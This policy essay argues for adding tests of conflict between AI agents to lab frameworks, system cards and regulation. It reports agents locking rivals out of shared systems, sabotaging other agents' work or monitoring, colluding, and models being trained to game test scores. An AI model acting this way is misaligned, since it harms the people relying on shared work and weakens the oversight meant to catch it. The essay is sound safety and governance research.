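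### Attach a safeguard to the test

A stand-down rule is the closest equivalent to a filter on weapons requests, and a developer can also apply it on its own. The rule would require an agent that finds another agent undoing its work to stop changing the shared system, leave the other agent's access alone and report to a person.

In many runs of Anthropic's backend experiment, the agents eventually did much of this, and most runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models settled within two hours. But some Mythos agents locked out their rivals first, so the rule has to apply from the start of a conflict.

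Suppose a company has 1,000 agents, each agent reports one conflict a week, and a person needs 15 minutes to read and resolve each report. That would take 250 hours a week, or about six full-time employees. Some work would also stop until a person answered, and a hostile agent could stage conflicts to stop other agents from working.

The rule will have failed if nobody reads the reports, or if agents stop fighting in tests but the company's logs show that they still fight in ordinary work.

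### Ask for a place in the system card first

OpenAI reported ARC's self-replication test in the GPT-4 system card six months before Anthropic set a threshold for that ability. Advocates of conflict evaluations could follow the same order and ask for routine reporting before they ask for a threshold.

Reporting results now takes less work. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source tool that turns a description of a behavior into a test. AI agents work out what to look for, write scenarios and play them out with the model being tested, and a judge model scores each transcript from 1 to 10. In a few days, the researchers built tests for four behaviors, including sabotage during long tasks, and ran them on 16 models. To check the tool, they instructed ten models to behave oddly, and its scores separated nine of them from normal versions. In the tenth case, the normal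 model promoted itself about as much as the one instructed to do so.

A conflict evaluation would take longer. In Bloom, an AI agent plays the user and invents the results of the model's actions, so it would also invent any rival agent unless somebody extends the tool. Gupta and colleagues found that changing the model that plays out the scenarios can shift the scores substantially.

Realistic group settings are also hard to build. Strange Loop Canon's *Aligned Agents Still Build Misaligned Organisations* recounts several failed attempts to simulate a company whose agents drift from the truth. In some, the prompts told agents to read carefully and correct outdated explanations, so the experiment mostly tested whether they followed instructions. In others, all the agents could see the same memo, and the company behaved like a group editing one note.

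Advocates could ask for the same four figures in every card: the number of runs, the share with an unauthorized lockout, the share in which agents reported to a person, and the share in which agents finished the work. The last figure is needed because a model that gave up on the work could otherwise look safe.

The drawback is that a company could publish these figures for years without acting on them. Dropping the test from its next card, as Anthropic seems to have done with Vending-Bench, would be a clear sign of failure.

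### Give regulators a test they can use

When the US government asked for self-replication results in 2023, at least one such test already existed. Advocates could likewise have a conflict test ready for the European Union, whose Code of Practice lists collusion and conflict as possible sources of systemic risk.

Advocates could start with METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based mainly on the Code. It includes "colluding or conflicting with other AI systems" among the tendencies a company should consider when it selects risks, but none of its example tests is for conflict between agents. The template is in the public domain, so advocates could publish an amended version with a conflict scenario, a working test and results for several developers' models.

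Under the template, a company also explains in its model cards why it included or excluded each risk it considered. If a large developer did this, outsiders might learn why it left out conflict.

Someone would have to maintain the test as models improve, and regulators might keep using an early version after researchers had found flaws in it. The effort would backfire if companies used one good score to argue that conflict is not a systemic risk and then stopped looking for it.

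### A sample framework entry

METR's template has a "Sabotage risk tier" for models that could sabotage safety-critical work inside an AI company. It lists the unacceptable outcomes, such as subverting monitoring, and the protections a company needs before using such a model internally. An entry for sabotage between one developer's agents could follow the same pattern:

Advocates could propose that a lab add a risk tier for models whose agents could sabotage the work, access or monitoring of its other agents, and so disrupt a safety-critical internal process. The lab would assume a model had reached this tier unless its agents, given incompatible instructions, completed 300 varied runs without an unauthorized lockout. Before deploying such a model internally, the lab would remove its agents' power to change one another's access. Agents that detected a conflict would have to stop, preserve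 all work and report to a named employee. A model from a different family would check agents' actions for sabotage and unreported conflicts. If these measures failed in testing, the lab would keep the agents off safety-critical systems until they passed. The lab would publish the results in each system card.

Every line has problems.

The word "could" in the risk tier entry comes from METR's wording. Every model in Anthropic's backend experiment could sabotage its rivals, so this line alone would not distinguish a dangerous model from a safe one. "Safety-critical" keeps the entry focused on severe harm, but the company decides which processes are safety-critical.

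The test's 300 runs suit a target lockout rate below 1%, but a model that locks out a rival only once in 1,000 runs would have a 26% chance of failing (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰), even though it meets that target. The pass criterion also doesn't cover deleted files or disguised code, and a model that did no work would pass.

The line on permissions is the strongest, because software can enforce it however the model behaves. It is still incomplete, since an agent can overwrite a rival's files without changing the rival's access. Agents that administer accounts also need to change access to do their job.

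An agent has to recognize a conflict before it can report one, and the agents in the backend experiment tended to assume deliberate obstruction. The stand-down line sets no deadline for the employee to respond and makes no exception for real intruders. An agent should report intruders, but somebody then has to stop them.

Anderson recommends that monitors come from a different model family than the model they monitor, since copies of one model may fail in the same way. Most developers would then have to either send confidential work to a competitor's model or run a weaker open model themselves.

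The consequence line is the only part of the entry that could stop the company from doing something it wants to do. For a developer that relies on agents for its research, the consequence might come close to a pause, so the company would have a strong reason to decide that its measures had passed. The entry should specify who makes that decision and whether the promise holds if competitors make no such promise. The discussion in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* includes a dispute over whether an earlier text about delaying AI development "if needed" had implied that a company would pause alone.

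*Reporting.* Publication lets outsiders compare models, but it also gives developers a number to improve.

### Training toward the score

Once a score is public, a developer may train its models to do well on the test without improving their behavior elsewhere. Researchers call this Goodharting, and Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview has a section on the risk. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, about AI agents that reduced ten kinds of misbehavior in other models, acknowledges a similar limit, that its evaluations are only proxies for real misalignment. The study also did not test whether the gains would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

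This objection is more serious for conflict tests than for weapons tests. If a developer lowers a model's biology score by removing its knowledge of pathogens, the danger also falls, at least until somebody restores the knowledge. But if the developer trains a model not to lock other agents out of a shared backend, the model may learn only to apologize and call a human in that setting, and might still sabotage a rival in a spreadsheet.

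Bloom can generate new scenarios for each run, which makes the test harder for a model to recognize. But the scenarios all come from one description of the behavior, so a model might still learn what they have in common. Evaluators could also keep some settings secret and compare test results with logs of real work. The safest course is to rely on the score as little as possible. For example, removing an agent's power to lock others out works equally well if the model has learned to recognize the test.

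### A place in a looser framework

Since frameworks became more flexible in 2026, advocates could spend years getting conflict into a document that no longer obliges anyone to do much.

Firm commitments were not fully reliable either. In May 2025, Anthropic introduced filters against biological weapons requests, as its policy then required for its most capable models. According to The Next Web, the company ran 133 million contractor chats without these filters over the next eleven months. The public learned this from Anthropic's August Risk Report, a type of report that the more flexible policy had introduced.

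Including a risk in a framework therefore commits a lab to less than it once did, but it may give the public more information. Anthropic publishes most new versions of its framework with the changes marked, so readers would notice if it dropped a risk. Since April 2026, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report and must approve the choice of reviewers. Advocates could ask for a section on conflict in the next report and a reviewer who knows the subject. These requests are smaller than asking for a threshold and would probably be easier to grant.

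### Rules, reputations and contracts between agents

The rules agents work under may matter more than which model they run on. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four games in which everyone does best if all cooperate but each player has an incentive not to. It used five models, one of them both with and without reasoning, and told each to maximize its own points.

In their prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. Suppose a contract makes any defector pay the other player 2 points. Against a cooperator, defecting then earns 1 point (3 − 2), while cooperating earns 2. Against a defector, cooperating earns 2 points (0 + 2), while defecting earns 1 because the two payments cancel out. Even a selfish player should therefore cooperate.

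A mediator can produce the same outcome without payments. Each player may delegate its move to the mediator, which cooperates for both players if both delegate and defects for a player who delegates alone. If one player delegates, the other gets 2 points by delegating too and at most 1 by refusing.

The other two mechanisms were repetition, in which the same players meet again and remember what happened, and reputation, in which players meet new partners and see those partners' past behavior. In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column shows the result after 1,000 rounds of simulated selection, in which models that earned more became more common.

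| Mechanism | Average score | Score after selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Reputation, showing a partner's own history | 0.321 | Not measured |
| Reputation, also showing its past partners' histories | 0.227 | Not measured |
| Mediation | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | 0.801 | 0.999 |

The same models almost never cooperated without binding contracts, but achieved 80% of the possible gain when they could make them. If a developer published a cooperation score without describing the rules, its customers would learn very little from it.

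Contracts helped far more in CoopEval than in the tests by Cobben and colleagues, perhaps because CoopEval's agents proposed contracts, voted on them and then received the adjusted points, instead of only reading about them. Reputation did badly because agents cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no history.

The games are simple, the models date from 2025 or earlier, and the researchers ran each combination only three times, although the runs totaled more than 50,000 decisions. Tewolde also cautions in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that the ranking applies to these versions of the mechanisms and that other designs might do better or worse.

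Two further problems keep the mechanisms from replacing conflict evaluations. First, cooperation can harm outsiders. The two shops selling phone chargers could use an enforceable contract to keep their prices high, and Tewolde and colleagues warn about collusion. Second, the players in CoopEval had no way to break the rules. The agents in Anthropic's backend experiment had administrator rights, and agents like them might have shut down the mediator. Before anyone relies on a contract between agents, somebody should test whether the agents will sabotage the system that enforces it.

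### Platforms and deployers

If rules matter this much, advocates should also talk to the people who write them. Whom they should approach first probably depends on the setting, given the levels of shared governance that Reid and colleagues describe.

| Where the agents meet | Whom to ask first | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Inside an AI developer | The developer | A stand-down rule, and a test of whether agents follow it |
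| Inside another company | That company | Separate permissions for each agent, and conflict results from the model's supplier |
| In a marketplace or on a shared cloud service | The operator | Rules that have been tested with agents from several developers |
| On the open internet | The company sending the agent | Tight limits on what the agent may do |

Platform operators have an advantage over developers because their rules bind every agent they admit, whoever made it. Tewolde proposes that designers publish "mechanism cards", modeled on AI companies' model cards, stating what a mechanism needs, what it guarantees in theory, how it performed and what safety failures testers saw. But there are many platforms, most have no safety framework to amend, and some may profit from high prices.

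Companies that deploy agents have influence as customers, but they currently have little data for comparing how models behave in multi-agent settings. Tewolde and colleagues identified only two benchmarks on multi-agent systems among the hundreds that three popular leaderboards tracked in April 2026. If a few large buyers asked for a lockout rate before signing a contract, developers would have a commercial reason to measure it.

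Developers are still the best people to approach about sabotage inside AI companies, because they make the models, run the agents and write the rules there. There are few of them, and a change they make to a model reaches all its users. For cartels, it is usually better to start with the marketplace, because a developer would have to act against its own customers.
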